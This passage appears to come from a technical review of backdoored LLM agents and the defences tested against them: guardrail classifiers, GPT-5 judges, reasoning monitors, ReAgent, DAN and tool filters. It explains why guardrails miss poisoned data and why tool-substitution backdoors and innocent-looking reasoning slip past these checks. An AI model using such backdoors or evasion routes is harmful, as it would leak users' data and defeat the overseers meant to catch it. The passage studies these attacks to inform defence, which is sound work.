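| Guardrail | WebArena data | τ-Bench data |
|---|---|---|
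| Granite Guardian | 0.11% (0.06%) | 0% (0.9%) |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% (0.62%) | 4.3% (6.3%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% (0.80%) | 0% (0.2%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% (9.32%) | 7.8% (51.8%) |

The checks tested each caught less than 8% of the poisoned data, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. It flagged clean data because customers in τ-Bench routinely give their addresses and card details.

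Runtime guardrails did little better. When the researchers tested Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall on heavily poisoned agents, the attack still succeeded every time on τ-Bench and about 94% to 95% of the time on WebArena. Similarly, Zhang and Pei found that two other guardrail products failed to stop Back-Reveal.

AprielGuard did better when the poison came from instructions planted in web pages that a teacher model had read. It flagged 69.3% of those examples and no clean ones, probably because the planted instructions look like an attack. Even so, more than 370 poisoned steps would have remained after screening, and in the direct-poisoning experiments 225 were enough for the backdoor to have some effect.

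Boisvert and colleagues also had three GPT-5 models judge the agents' actions during the tasks.

| Judge | WebArena: attacks detected | WebArena: false positives | τ-Bench: attacks detected | τ-Bench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.09% | 0% | 87.50% | 59.32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.19% |
| GPT-5 | 29.09% | 0% | 23.08% | 34.29% |

The researchers explain that the same call can be harmless or harmful depending on the request. Sending a customer's details to another company's server may be a normal part of arranging a delivery, but it's a leak if the customer only asked to change a password. A check that examines only the call gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, it also needs the user's request and the steps that led to the call.

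That explanation seems right, but it may not fully account for the gap between the two benchmarks. The judges' instructions for WebArena told them to look for attempts to smuggle data out, while those for τ-Bench did not. The τ-Bench percentages may also come from very few cases, since 87.50% could be 7 attacks out of 8 and 23.08% could be 3 out of 13. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions on both benchmarks and many more τ-Bench runs. The WebArena results already suggest that a more capable judge isn't always better, because GPT-5 caught far fewer attacks than either of the smaller models.

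SilentCall's judge had an easier job than a judge for a customer-service agent would have. It was instructed to treat secrets, outside destinations and anything beyond the user's request as warning signs, and a coding agent seldom has a good reason to upload all of a user's credentials. A customer-service judge would need information about which outside services the company uses. It would also have to account for clean agents that break the company's rules, as many of those tested on τ-Bench did.

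### What the written reasoning reveals

A monitor can also read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. The Kerkoporta agents acknowledged the trigger in their reasoning. When Syros and colleagues left these acknowledgements out of the training data, the attack's success rate in new repositories fell to 1% or less.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of catching them, although Syros and colleagues didn't test one. The experiment shows what these models needed in order to learn the attack, but it doesn't show whether deleting suspicious sentences from a trained agent's reasoning would stop the attack.

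Larger models may be able to carry out the attack without the acknowledgements. On tasks similar to the training data, the 4B agent trained without them succeeded only 1.6% of the time, while the 9B agent succeeded 60.9% of the time. Syros and colleagues suggest that the 9B model's greater capacity explains the difference. If so, a still larger model might carry out the attack in new repositories without mentioning it. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the 9B agent never succeeded in new repositories.

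SilentCall's poisoned conversations contained no added reasoning about the date, but its backdoor still worked reliably, at least in tests that resembled the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues don't report what the agents wrote in their reasoning. An explicit acknowledgement in the reasoning is strong evidence of a backdoor, but reasoning that looks innocent doesn't rule one out.

### Why substitution passes these checks

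When an agent replaces one translation service with another, it still makes only the call that the task requires. Nothing about an ordinary translation request should lead the classifier to label it critical. A judge who checks whether the user's request warrants the call should conclude that it does, because the user asked for a translation. The agent's reasoning need not reveal the substitution either, since the agent can write, as a clean agent would, that the task requires a translator and name the one it will use.

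*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* proposes a different kind of check, called ReAgent, which looks for contradictions in the agent's behaviour. At each step, it compares the thought $t_i$ with the action $a_i$. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's request from its thoughts alone, and ReAgent compares this reconstruction, $q'$, with the real request, $q$. It raises an alarm unless

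$$\kappa_{\text{exec}}(t_i,a_i)=1\ \text{ for every step } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa_{\text{plan}}(q,q')=1$$

where $\kappa$ is 1 if the two things are consistent and 0 if they aren't. An attacker who changes only the action creates a contradiction between thought and action. An attacker who changes both may leave traces in the reconstructed request. The suspect model makes these comparisons itself, so the method relies on the backdoor leaving its judgement intact.

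*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* reports good results against some attacks. When a GPT-3.5-Turbo agent deleted database rows that the user hadn't asked it to delete, only 2% to 4% of the attacks escaped detection. For shopping agents that favoured one brand of sneakers, 10% to 48% escaped, depending on the model and the type of attack. ReAgent also raised false alarms on 12% to 24% of harmless shopping tasks. Sometimes the cause was a trivial difference in wording, as when the model reconstructed a request for shoes "below $40.00" as one for shoes within the user's price range.

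ReAgent caught some of the shopping attacks because the reconstructed request included a brand that the user had never mentioned. The same check would not distinguish a backdoored translation agent from a clean one, because the thoughts of both name a tool that the user never mentioned. If ReAgent treated every unrequested tool name as a contradiction, it would raise an alarm for nearly every translation, and if it ignored these names, it would miss the substitution of one tool for another.

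ReAgent's developers acknowledge that it struggles when a malicious action fits the user's request. They did not test it against backdoors that substitute one tool for another, and no published work appears to test any defence against them.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues did test a defence on their two shopping attacks. It was an existing method called DAN, developed for models that classify text. DAN looks at a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and measures how far they are from those for clean examples:

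$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden states for one of the agent's thoughts, $\mu$ is their average over clean examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they normally vary. A thought with an unusually large distance is suspicious.

The researchers set the threshold so that DAN would wrongly reject 5% of clean examples. At that threshold, it missed 95% to 96% of the Query-Attack examples and all of the Observation-Attack examples. Even when they specified which turn to examine, DAN missed 83% to 91% of the Query-Attack examples and still missed every Observation-Attack example. They think the payload was hard to find because it was only a short phrase in a long thought.

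The paper didn't test DAN on the translation agent, but it argued that this agent's backdoor would be harder to detect because the observations and final answer don't change. That reason isn't very convincing, because DAN examines the agent's thoughts, which the attack does change. A better reason is that the change may be only a tool's name, a short phrase in a longer thought. Even so, the failure of a 2022 method on a 2023 model is weak evidence of what newer methods could detect.

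### How much one call can reveal

The difference between an added call and a substitution can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a backdoored agent makes a certain call in a share $r$ of runs and a clean agent makes it in a share $c$. Seeing the call once multiplies the odds that the agent is backdoored by

$$\frac{r}{c}$$

For SilentCall's upload, $r$ is nearly 1 when the trigger is present. The clean baselines never made the upload in 12,000 runs, so $c$ is probably below 0.00025, and a single upload multiplies the odds by about 4,000 or more. If a clean agent picks a particular translator a third of the time, seeing that choice once multiplies the odds by at most 3. No rule based on one such translation can do much better, because a clean agent often produces exactly the same trajectory.

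A check on many runs can detect a preference that no check on a single run can, because the evidence adds up. If the runs are independent, ten translations in a row with the same tool multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

This check then requires knowing $c$, the rate at which clean agents choose the tool. If $c$ is 90%, ten uses in a row multiply the odds of a backdoor by less than 3. Yang and colleagues' clean agent gives a poor estimate of $c$ because its training data didn't include the target tool.

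Even with a good baseline, a higher share for one tool can have causes other than poisoned weights. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites a tool's name and description to make agents choose it more often. A DeepSeek agent picked the manipulated tool about 60% of the time, and agents built on Gemini and Llama usually picked it 20% to 40% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. In preliminary tests, Qwen 2.5 also showed a strong bias toward whichever tool was listed first.

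A tester could try to separate these causes by shuffling the list and swapping the tools' descriptions. If the preference followed a description to another tool, the wording would probably be the cause. If it stayed with the same name, training would be a more likely cause, though a clean model might also favor that name. Running the same test on a clean model would help to check this. A strong preference might show up within a few dozen requests, but a slight one could take hundreds to detect.

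### Taking the choice away from the model

An operator can prevent a trained preference from having any effect without detecting it. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a defence called a tool filter, which limits an agent to the tools relevant to the current task by giving it descriptions of only those tools. *ToolFence* compares this and other defences on attacks such as those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, so its results don't show how well a filter works when the weights contain a backdoor.

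Checking only that a tool is relevant is too weak a rule for the translation agent, because all three translators are relevant. The operator would have to choose one translator and have the surrounding software reject calls to the others. The suspect model must not make that choice, because its trained preference could affect the filter too.

A list of permitted tools wouldn't stop SilentCall, because the upload goes through the shell, which the agent also needs for the legitimate command. The operator would have to restrict what a command can do, for example by blocking connections to unfamiliar servers. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent could still do harm through approved connections, such as email.

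If an agent can use only one approved translator, a backdoor can't make it send text to a rival service. But the agent then has no fallback when that translator is unavailable, and the operator has to decide which company to trust with users' contracts and medical letters.
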